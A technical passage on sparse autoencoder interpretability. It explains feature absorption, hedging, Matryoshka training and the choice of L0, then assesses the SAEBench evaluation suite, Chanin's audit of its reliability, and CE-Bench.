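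One latent in layer 3 fires on most words that begin with S and has an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it hurt the model's ability to name the letter far more than ablating any other latent did. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the information about S that the SAE had put in the latent for "short".

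The *absorption rate* measures how often this happens for a given letter:

1. Find the letter's main latents. Start with a probe that uses the single best latent, and add another as long as it raises the probe's F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Find the words that the full probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
3. For each of these words, estimate how far ablating each latent would lower the model's score for the right letter, relative to its average score for the other letters.
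4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

For example, if the probe gets 1,000 S words right, the main latents miss 150 of them, and 60 of those pass step 4, the absorption rate is 6%. The other 90 also lower recall, but the metric doesn't count them as absorption.

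Step 1 also detects *feature splitting*, in which several narrower latents replace a general one. One of the Gemma SAEs has a latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with an uppercase "L", and using both raised F1 by about 0.08. Splitting does less damage than absorption because the narrower latents are easy to find and together still cover the concept. But if the model has a single variable for the letter, neither latent matches it.

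Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on two other small models. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the effect of width, from a tiny model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", because that name had its own latent.

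The absorption rate probably underestimates the problem in the SAEs it covers. It doesn't count partial absorption or cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a different token, so ablating latents at the original word has little effect. On the other hand, first letters may be especially prone to absorption. "Short" always starts with S, whereas most concepts have looser relationships, which the toy results suggest lead to milder absorption. A researcher also can't calculate the rate for an arbitrary latent, because the metric requires labels for the concept and a prompt that gets the model to use it.

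### Hedging

Absorption needs an SAE with room for both features. Suppose instead that the SAE has only one latent for the same pair. The right solution would be for it to represent g and ignore s. But let its direction be g cos θ + s sin θ, for both encoder and decoder, so that θ is the angle by which it tilts towards s. The squared error is sin²θ on tokens with only the general feature and 1 − sin 2θ on tokens with both. The average is

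0.08 sin²θ + 0.02 (1 − sin 2θ)

With no tilt, this loss is 0.020. It reaches its minimum of about 0.015 at a tilt of 13°, where the latent has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with g and 0.23 with s. Reconstructing both features imperfectly gives a lower loss than reconstructing one perfectly. A stronger sparsity penalty barely reduces the tilt, because the latent fires on the same tokens whether or not it is tilted.

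In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect and trained a single-latent SAE on two features with the same 4-to-1 ratio. The latent's similarity to the specific feature was about a quarter of its similarity to the general one, close to the calculated ratio of 0.24.

Hedging also occurs without a hierarchy. When two features tended to occur together, the latent included some of the second feature, although a strong L1 penalty could prevent this because the mixture made the latent fire more often. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative component of the second, and no L1 penalty removed it. When the features were independent, the latent was correct. Since the features of a language model are surely correlated and probably outnumber the latents, Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be the norm.

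They tested this on Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and training it further alongside a copy without them. If an old latent's decoder direction contains part of a feature that now has its own latent, it should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. The movement was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above the random baseline at 65,536, the largest width tested. In one case, they added a single latent, which learned to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new direction was for "rel", an attribute used in such links.

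The rise at narrow widths fits the theory well. The small effect that remains at large widths is weaker evidence, because random directions may be too easy a baseline. The new latents and any noise in the old ones both come from training on the same activations, so they might overlap more than random directions do even without hedging.

### Matryoshka training and what it costs

Making an SAE narrower reduces absorption but increases hedging, and making it wider does the reverse. Bussmann and colleagues proposed Matryoshka training as a way to have a wide SAE without the absorption. Its loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors of nested groups of latents:

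loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂₁ uses only the smallest group of latents, x̂₂ uses the next larger group, and x̂ₙ uses all the latents. In the running example, suppose the smallest group contains only the general latent. If that latent fires on all the general tokens, the group's error is 0.02, because it misses s on 2% of tokens. If the latent doesn't fire on "short", the group misses both directions there and its error doubles to 0.04. The specific latent can't reduce this error because it isn't in the group, so absorption no longer lowers the total loss unless the sparsity penalty is very large.

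In tests on Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, the results were as follows:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | – | about 50% longer |

The lower explained variance is a reasonable tradeoff, and it is expected because absorption improves reconstruction at a given L0. A less obvious drawback is hedging. The smallest group is in effect a very narrow SAE, and its single general latent can reduce the group's error from 0.020 to 0.015 by tilting towards the specific feature.

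In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues try to balance absorption against hedging by giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss. Absorption adds a negative amount of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder row, hedging adds a positive amount, and the right weight makes them roughly cancel. In a toy model with one parent feature and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave a nearly perfect SAE. In Gemma 2 2B, weighting each group at about 0.75 times the next larger one did better than either ordinary or standard Matryoshka training on several measures, and absorption stayed low. One measure that should have agreed with the others improved at higher weights, which they could not explain. They also found that a single weight can't always balance the two effects for every feature.

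*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that Matryoshka training does not guarantee the same useful latents in every run. Other proposals change the objective. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to choosing latents separately for each sample, and adds a term that encourages consistent choices across a batch. It reports less of both faults without worse reconstruction. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts co-occurrence in the training text and reports less absorption in Gemma 2 2B and a smaller model. That approach fits the derivation, since absorption saves nothing on tokens where the two features don't occur together.

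### Too few active latents

An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still learn the wrong directions if its L0 is too low. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions. A occurs alone on 20% of tokens, B alone on 20%, both on 40%, and neither on the rest, so a token has 1.2 features on average. The SAE has two latents, but only one can be active on each token.

If the latents point exactly along A and B, the SAE misses one feature whenever both are present, and its average squared error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If the first latent instead points halfway between A and B, it reconstructs tokens with both features perfectly. On tokens with only A, it produces half of each direction, for a squared error of 0.5. The second latent still reconstructs tokens with only B. The average error is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, a quarter of the error with the correct directions.

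*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows the same thing with 50 planted features, of which 11 were active at once on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. Yet that SAE's mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0. Researchers commonly compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and the correct SAE would look worse on such a plot. An L0 that was too high (18) also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct.

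As with hedging, the sign of the mixing followed the correlation. In a smaller model, latents picked up positive components of features that tended to occur with their own and negative components of features that tended not to. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct solution is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. The proof doesn't account for the signs, because it implies positive mixing whenever two features sometimes occur together, even if they are independent, and their trained SAEs showed no mixing for independent features. The proof leaves out the learned offsets that the trained SAEs had, which may explain the difference.

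### Choosing L0

Nobody knows how many features are active at once in a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their decoder directions will be more alike. They therefore average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

c = average of |cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)| over all pairs i, j

In the toy models, c was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, c rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small probes built on the latents also did best at roughly that L0. The correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is estimated at 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs checked had an L0 below 100.

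Finding the lowest c requires training a series of SAEs. The curve can also be nearly flat over a wide range, and this test is recommended mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low. A method that adjusts L0 during training worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning in language models. The L0 has to start high, because an SAE that began with too low an L0 kept many of its wrong latents after the L0 was corrected. Starting too high did no lasting harm. JumpReLU SAEs were less sensitive to the setting in the toy model and settled near the true L0 over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

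The figure of 200 is hard to reconcile with the first-letter experiments. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues found the best F1 at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B's layers and 50–100 in the second. They scored single latents, whereas the later study used probes that could combine 16 latents, and the SAEs were different too. The best L0 also varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest values. A real SAE may therefore have no single correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found hints of this at an L0 of 750, where some latents seemed to have become purer and others more mixed. The correct L0 also depends on width. When they halved the number of latents in the toy model, it fell from 11 to about 7.6.

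### What an explanation score would catch

We can calculate the simulation score that each latent in the two-feature examples would get, assuming that the explanation names the latent's own feature, the simulator predicts activity exactly where that feature is present, and the scoring text is a large random sample.

| Latent | Cosine similarity with its feature | Recall | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|---|
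| General latent after absorption | 1.00 | 80% | 0.88 |
| Specific latent after absorption | 0.71 | 100% | 1.00 |
| General latent with hedging | 0.97 | 100% | 0.996 |
| First latent, L0 too low | 0.71 | 100% | 0.91 |
| Second latent, L0 too low | 1.00 | 33% | 0.41 |

The score depends on when and how strongly a latent fires, not on its decoder direction. The absorbing latent for "short" gets a perfect score, although half of what it adds to the reconstruction is a different feature. Hedging also barely affects the score. A latent with exactly the right direction scores lowest because it fires on only a third of B's tokens. If the explainer described that latent as "B without A", the score could fail to show even this fault.

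A score of 0.88 for the general latent would look excellent to anyone who didn't know that 1 was possible. Detection scoring already tends to be insensitive to low recall, and it is even less sensitive here because a passage that contains "short" will often contain another word on which the latent fires. If tokens are independent, only about 6% of random 21-token windows, the size SAEBench uses, contain an absorbed token and no other token with the general feature.

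Bussmann and colleagues provide some evidence from a real model. Their Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs had comparable automated interpretability scores, although absorption was ten times as common in the BatchTopK SAE at an L0 of 40. Splitting should be just as hard to detect, since "uppercase L" and "lowercase l" are both accurate descriptions of the resulting latents. Explanation scores are most likely to reveal severe mixing, where a latent fires on several unrelated things, provided the explainer and the judge are both shown the weaker activations.

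A mismatch between a latent's encoder row and its decoder direction might be a sign of absorption, and checking for it needs no labels. In the running example, the encoder row is g − s and the decoder direction is g, with a cosine similarity of 0.71. Chanin and colleagues suggest this check but note that mismatches can have other causes. The check would also miss hedging, which shifts the encoder and decoder together.

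## SAEBench and how far its scores can be trusted

An SAE with absorbed or mixed latents can have a lower reconstruction error than a correct one with the same L0. Even so, most researchers who proposed new SAE designs judged them mainly by how well they reconstructed activations at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to replace that single comparison with eight tests. They released a trial version in December 2024 and the full version in March 2025, and it became the standard suite. In May 2026, Chanin, who is also a co-author of SAEBench, published an audit of it and advised researchers to stop using two of the eight tests.

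### Why researchers wanted more than one score

Karvonen and colleagues regard good reconstruction at a low L0 as necessary but not sufficient for a useful SAE. Other tests existed, but each covered only one property, such as legibility, or worked only in special cases, such as board games. So researchers who wanted a quick comparison used reconstruction.

SAEBench tests how well an SAE reconstructs activations, how legible its latents are, how well they detect concepts a person has chosen, and how well they separate different concepts. Karvonen and colleagues wanted the whole suite to run automatically, take no more than two hours per SAE and give the same result each time. On a gaming graphics card, it takes about 110 minutes per SAE, after a one-off setup of about two and a half hours. The team decided against an overall score because any weighting of the tests would be arbitrary and could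 hide trade-offs.

### Loss recovered and sparse probing

*Loss recovered* measures how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its real activation vector:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) ÷ (H − H₀)

H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss with the vector set to zero. The score is 1 if the reconstruction does not increase the loss and 0 if it is no better than a vector of zeros.

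Setting the vector to zero usually raises the loss so much that high scores are easy to get. If H is 2.5, H* is 3.0 and H₀ is 12, the score is 9 ÷ 9.5, or about 0.95. Yet the loss has risen by 0.5, which means that the model typically gives the right token about 40% less probability. Loss recovered also measures the reconstruction as a whole, so it can't show whether any particular latent is a concept.

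*Sparse probing* measures how well a few latents can detect a labelled concept:

1. Run labelled texts of up to 128 tokens through the model and the SAE, and average each latent's activation over each text.
2. Find the k latents whose averages differ most between texts with the concept and texts without it.
3. Train a simple classifier on those k values with 4,000 texts, and measure its accuracy on 1,000 others.

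SAEBench does this for 35 yes/no tasks from five datasets, which cover professions in short biographies, product categories and sentiment in reviews, human languages, programming languages, and news topics. Karvonen and colleagues use k values of 1, 2 and 5 but concentrate on 1, because a concept is easiest to interpret when it has its own latent. All their SAEs did much better than the same procedure applied to single entries of the activation vector. That baseline had an accuracy of 0.65 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

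This tests detection accuracy less strictly than measuring a latent's precision and recall would, because the classifier sets its own threshold. A latent that fires far too often can still score well if it fires more strongly on the right texts.

### Swapping facts about Paris and Tokyo

RAVEL, which Huang, Wu and others introduced in 2024, measures whether an experimenter can change one fact about a thing without changing others. The SAEBench version works as follows:

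1. Collect prompts about cities and Nobel Prize winners that the model completes correctly, such as "Paris is in the country of" and "People in Paris speak the language".
2. Encode the activation vectors for "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE.
3. Use 7,000 labelled examples to train a mask, which determines for each latent whether Tokyo's value should replace Paris's.
4. Decode the mixed list of latent values, put the resulting vector back into the model in place of the one for "Paris", and read the completions.

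The *cause* score is the model's success rate on the fact that should change, for example, saying that Paris is in Japan. The *isolation* score is its success rate on the facts that should stay the same, for example, still saying that Parisians speak French. The *disentanglement* score is the average of the two.

A mask that swaps nothing would score 0 on cause and about 1 on isolation, and one that swaps everything would score roughly the opposite. Both would average about 0.5, so a disentanglement score of 0.7 is less impressive than it looks. A supervised method that learned its own directions for each kind of fact reached 0.87.

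RAVEL gives evidence that the language model uses the latents, because the model itself produces the answers. But this evidence is about a set of latents, possibly a large one, that the experimenter chose using labels. It doesn't show that any one latent stands for "country".

### Removing a concept from a probe or a model

*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned the wrong thing. In one version, the experimenter trains it to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it comes to rely partly on gender. The experimenter then trains a second probe to predict gender, finds the n latents that contribute most to it, and ablates them. If they contain the information about gender and little else, the first probe should get better at telling professors from nurses in a balanced set:

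SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) ÷ (A_fair − A_biased)

All three terms are accuracies on the balanced set. A_biased is the first probe's accuracy before the ablation, A_ablated is its accuracy afterwards, and A_fair is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended concept. If these are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95, the score is (0.80 − 0.70) ÷ (0.95 − 0.70), or 0.40.

*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) doesn't need correlated labels. The experimenter trains one probe for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker, and ablates the n latents most relevant to one of them:

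TPP = accuracy lost by that class's probe − average accuracy lost by the other probes

If ablating the latents for attorneys lowers the attorney probe's accuracy by 0.15 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.03 on average, the score for that class is 0.12. SAEBench averages these scores over the classes.

Both tests subtract the ablated latents' contributions from the activation vector x and give the result to the probes:

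x′ = x − (f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ)

Here fᵢ is an ablated latent's activation value and wᵢ is its decoder direction. The tests are fast because the rest of the language model never processes x′. For the same reason, they only measure how neatly a few latents contain the information that a probe reads. The model might not use that information.

The *unlearning* test measures how suppressing certain latents changes the model's own answers. The experimenter looks for latents that fire often on text about dangerous biology but rarely on Wikipedia articles, and takes the top 10 or 20. Whenever one of them fires, the experimenter replaces its value with a large negative number. The model then answers multiple-choice questions that it originally got right, some on dangerous biology and others on unrelated subjects such as geography. SAEBench tries 16 combinations of settings, keeps those that leave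 accuracy on the unrelated subjects above 99%, and reports the lowest biology accuracy among them. Gemma 2 2B did well enough on only one of the existing question sets for such tests, so the score covers a single topic.

The other two tests are the automated-interpretability score, with its floor of 71%, and a version of the absorption rate. SAEBench's version estimates absorption from decoder directions instead of ablation, so it works in every layer and also counts partial absorption.

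| Test | Claim it addresses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Use | Covers the whole reconstruction, not single latents |
| Automated interpretability | Legibility | Hardly affected by low recall |
| Sparse probing | Detection accuracy | Ignores decoder directions |
| Absorption | Detection accuracy (recall) | Covers only first letters |
| RAVEL | Use | Covers sets of latents chosen with labels |
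| SCR and TPP | Detection accuracy, and whether concepts have separate latents | Affect a probe, not the model |
| Unlearning | Use | Covers one topic |

None of the tests measures recovery.

### What SAEBench found

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs, each with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. They compared seven designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, Gated and P-anneal. Gated SAEs calculate separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. P-anneal SAEs use a sparsity penalty that gradually becomes more like L0 during training. All the SAEs for a given model were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

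Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests: absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sparse probing, though Karvonen and colleagues describe the sparse probing result as "near best" on their project page. At L0 values below 100, Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered, and BatchTopK came first. Someone who compared the designs only on reconstruction would therefore have passed over the one that did best on most of the other tests.

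This advantage was clearest in the widest SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, at L0 values from 40 to 200. Above 200, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the rest. In Pythia-160M they had no advantage on SCR, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and gender poorly. Designs meant mainly to improve reconstruction often scored about the same as each other on the other tests.

In the trial version of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than newer designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved their training method, ReLU SAEs had the most. They think the earlier result came from the large number of latents that never fired. SAEBench rankings of designs therefore also reflect how the SAEs were trained.

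Making SAEs wider improved loss recovered and legibility for every design, but it also increased absorption, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. SCR scores generally rose with width for Matryoshka SAEs but fell for most other designs. Most designs still got worse with width when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of ablated latents from 5 to 500, so ablating a smaller share of a wider SAE may not be the only reason for the drop. They suspect feature splitting, which would spread a concept over more latents than the test removes. The Gemma Scope SAEs showed the same pattern up to a million latents, with better legibility but more absorption and lower SCR and TPP scores.

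No single L0 was best on every metric. Latents were easier to interpret at low L0, while higher values improved loss recovered, RAVEL and TPP scores and reduced absorption. Sparse probing and SCR scores were often highest at intermediate values. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, which is below the 200 to 250 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later estimated for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B.

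TPP scores peaked at L0 values above 400 and SCR scores did not, even though the two tests are supposed to measure nearly the same thing. TPP scores were also higher for SAEs trained on a randomly initialised model than for those trained on the finished one. Karvonen and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from that comparison, because probes on the untrained model start from a lower accuracy. Still, both results were early signs that TPP might not measure what its designers intended.

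### How much a score changes when the test is repeated

Chanin began by listing what a good test of SAE quality should do:

- The score should be higher for better SAEs wherever their true quality is known.
- It should rise as an SAE trains.
- It should barely change when someone repeats the test with a different random seed.
- Differences between SAEs should be much larger than the fluctuations from one training checkpoint to the next.
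- Settings that are supposed to be interchangeable, such as the number of latents to ablate, should rank SAEs in the same order.

To measure the effect of the seed, Chanin ran the tests five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE (about 65,000 latents), so any variation came from the tests. The table includes *sae-probes*, a larger version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, which was added to SAEBench after its publication.

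| Test | Average score | Relative noise | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 2.8% | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, n = 10 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.008 | 0.031 |
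| SCR, n = 500 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, n = 50 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column gives the gap that two SAEs need, with one run each, before a researcher can be 95% confident that the difference isn't noise. If s is the standard deviation, the gap is

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The √2 allows for noise in both scores, and the 2.78 for estimating s from only five runs. For TPP with 50 ablated latents, the gap is nearly as large as the score itself, so another SAE would have to score almost twice as high to be reliably better.

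The relative noise of 23% is high partly because the average score is close to zero, and the standard deviation is no larger than that of SCR at n = 500. At the same setting, Chanin found lower relative noise for other SAEs: 18% for a narrower Gemma Scope SAE, 7% for one trained on GPT-2 small and 6% for one trained on Llama 3.1 8B. TPP was noisier on both Gemma SAEs with 10 or 20 latents, at 31% to 39%.

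RAVEL's disentanglement score, the average of its cause and isolation scores, varies much less from run to run than either of them. If the two scores varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but it is actually 0.001. They must therefore move in opposite directions, probably because some masks swap more latents than others. The average is steady enough for comparing SAEs, but neither score is reliable on its own.

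SAEBench's tests are meant to be reproducible, and with a fixed seed they give the same number every time. Fixing the seed hides the noise without reducing it, but averaging runs with different seeds does reduce it. By Chanin's formula, averaging three runs per SAE lowers the smallest reliable difference from 3.9 to about 2.3 standard deviations.

### Scores during training

For the next part of the audit, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and ran SAEBench at 28 points during training. Scores for sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretability and RAVEL's disentanglement rose over time, but scores for SCR and TPP often fell.

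TPP rose in all four SAEs when 10 or fewer latents were ablated, but fell in all four when 50 or more were. SCR also fell in all four with 50 or more ablated. With 10 ablated, SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, or roughly 0.09 and 0.05 over the whole run. Both declines are larger than the 0.031 that noise could explain.

Chanin treats the decline in SCR scores during training as a clear sign of a bad test, since it implies that a barely trained SAE is better than a fully trained one. That is probably right for most purposes, but Chanin assumes that SAEs improve in every respect as they train. Karvonen and colleagues noted in 2024 that absorption increases with training time. If training spreads information about gender over more latents, ablating ten of them will remove less of it, and the falling score might be accurate.

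For each score, Chanin also compared the spread between the four SAEs with the fluctuations between checkpoints. The spread was 14 times as large for reconstruction error, five to seven times for sae-probes, 2.6 times for RAVEL's disentanglement score and 1.8 times for automated interpretability. For RAVEL's cause and isolation scores the ratio was 1 or less, so choosing the better SAE from one checkpoint would be close to guessing at random.

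These four SAEs were very different, but researchers more often compare small variations on one design. Chanin therefore also trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, each from three random starts. Only seven of the 34 scores differed between versions by clearly more than chance: four basic measures such as reconstruction error, two sae-probes scores, and RAVEL's disentanglement score. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.44 for the very different SAEs but only 0.08 for the similar ones. Even sparse probing with one latent and sparse probing with ten tended to rank the similar SAEs in opposite orders.

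The four versions may have been about equally good, in which case no test should separate them. But researchers have published improvements based on differences about this small, which a single run of most SAEBench tests can't confirm.

### Scores against planted features

A steady score that rises with training could still measure the wrong thing. Chanin therefore adapted sparse probing, SCR and TPP to SynthSAEBench and ran them on the 35 SAEs trained on its planted features. Chanin assumed that each SAE, with its 4,096 latents, would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. The next table gives the rank correlation between each score and the MCC, which measures how well decoder directions match the planted ones. Its three columns are for increasing numbers of latents.

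| Test | Fewest latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP, common features (n = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features (n = 10, 100, 500) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR (n = 10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked the truth reasonably well, but only for features the SAEs could be expected to learn, as it should. For single rare features, the correlation was close to zero. Probing scores can also saturate. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected common features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCCs varied widely and none reached 0.8.

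TPP with ten latents had no relation to the MCC, and its correlation with the latents' average F1 was −0.69. It also ranked SAEs better when the classes were rare features that the SAEs had no latents for. With more latents, its correlation with the MCC improved, but at those settings TPP scores fell during training.

SCR with ten latents had a respectable correlation of 0.65, but it ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin built this perfect SAE, or *oracle*, using the 4,096 most common planted features as decoder directions and giving its latents exactly the right values.

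A plausible explanation is that the test always removes the same number of latents. In the oracle, the unwanted concept occupies one or two latents, so ablating ten also removes eight or nine mostly unrelated ones. Some of those may carry information the probe needs. An SAE that spreads the concept over ten latents loses less from the same ablation. This would also explain why the correlation becomes strongly negative at n = 500, since the better an SAE separates its concepts, the more unrelated concepts the ablation removes.

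Chanin repeated the test on three variations of the synthetic data. Among the trained SAEs, SCR's correlation with the MCC ranged from 0.90, when feature strengths varied more, to −0.10, when features fired more often. Each variation had only five trained SAEs, so these correlations are rough.

Chanin concludes that researchers should avoid both TPP and SCR. The case is strong against TPP and equally strong against SCR with large numbers of latents. It is weaker against SCR with ten latents, which tracked the planted features about as well as sparse probing did on the main data.

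### What this means for the Matryoshka result

Matryoshka SAEs came first on five tests, including SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues ran both of these with 20 ablated latents. By Chanin's figures for that setting, two SAEs' TPP scores would have to differ by at least 0.063 to tell the SAEs apart, but the average score was only 0.045. The TPP result therefore adds very little evidence in favor of Matryoshka SAEs.

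The SCR result is harder to dismiss. Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical designs led by 30–40% on SCR and absorption. A 30% lead on a typical score of about 0.26 would be about 0.08, more than twice the smallest reliable difference of 0.031. SCR's correlation with the MCC was also still positive at 20 latents. The leads on RAVEL and absorption don't depend on either of the disputed tests, although the absorption lead is less surprising because Matryoshka training is designed to prevent absorption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found Matryoshka SAEs best at recovering planted features, but Korznikov and colleagues did not. The Matryoshka result looks sound for wide SAEs at moderate L0, but fewer tests support it than the original count implies.

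### Why the larger probing set does best

Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable of the tests. It is based on work by Kantamneni, Engels and others (2025). Their paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that SAEs have no consistent advantage over ordinary probing methods. Its tasks are now available as a separate package, the *SAE Probes Benchmark*.

It differs from the original sparse probing in two ways. It uses 113 datasets, so the average depends less on any one of them. It also tries several strengths of regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme weights in the classifier, and chooses the one that works best on held-out data, which makes the result less sensitive to how the experimenter trained the classifier. The standard deviation between runs fell from 0.009 in the original to 0.001 with one latent, and from 0.003 to 0.002 with five. The audit tested both changes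 together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

However, sae-probes tests only part of an SAE. Chanin took a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents and shuffled its decoder directions, so each latent fired exactly as before but had the wrong direction. A second SAE had random weights and the same L0. The scores below come from a shortened version of SAEBench, so they don't match the earlier figures exactly.

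| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, n = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, n = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder made no difference to either form of probing or to automated interpretability, because these tests use only the latents' activation values. An SAE could therefore get the top score on all three even if all its decoder directions were wrong. The random SAE also scored about 0.74 on probing, so only the narrow range above that is useful.

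A good sae-probes score is therefore evidence that a latent fires accurately, but not that its direction is accurate, and recovery requires both. The score correlated with the MCC on synthetic data because SAEs that fired accurately also tended to have accurate directions. That will often be true of SAEs trained in the normal way, but not when absorption has mixed a second direction into a latent, as it did with the latent for "short". Of the tests that Chanin recommends, only RAVEL's disentanglement score and the reconstruction measures would reveal a wrong direction.

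### What the audit could not test

Chanin could not check automated interpretability or RAVEL against planted features, because synthetic features have no meaning for a judge to describe and RAVEL needs a language model that answers questions. Both tests give steady scores that improve with training, but nobody has shown that an SAE with a higher score on either one matches the true features more closely. These are SAEBench's main tests of legibility and use, so claims about those two properties remain the least well validated.

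The audit left out the absorption test, which Chanin helped build for SAEBench, on the grounds that it diagnoses one fault rather than measuring general quality. It also left out unlearning, which Chanin considers a test for chat models. The experiments with checkpoints used only one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and each of the four very different SAEs was trained just once. Chanin acknowledges that a test can pass every check and still be biased on real language models.

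SCR and TPP are still in use. In early May 2026, the description of SAEBench's software, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, listed both alongside the new probing set. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) includes both among its SAEBench scores. Results like these are easier to interpret when researchers report the number of ablated latents and the variation between seeds, since the audit shows that either can change the ranking.

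### CE-Bench

*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) offers an alternative to SAEBench's legibility score that doesn't need a language model as judge. It compares how latents respond to pairs of contrasting stories. The stories cover 1,000 familiar subjects, and GPT-4.1 wrote five pairs about each. In one pair, one story describes an immensely powerful computer that solves the world's problems, and the other describes a useless device sitting in a dusty corner.

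For each pair, they average every latent's activation over each story, which gives two lists of numbers, V₁ and V₂. They then calculate

contrast = the largest entry of |V₁ − V₂|

independence = the largest entry of |(V₁ + V₂) − average of (V₁ + V₂) over all pairs|

The contrast score is high if some latent responds very differently to the two stories. The independence score is high if some latent responds to this subject much more or much less than to most others. The final score is

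contrast + independence − 0.25 × sparsity

The sparsity term penalises SAEs with many active latents. Gulko and colleagues also rescale the entries before taking the largest, but the paper doesn't make clear how. If they rescaled each list to run from 0 to 1, the largest entry would always be 1, yet one of their examples has a contrast score of 109.

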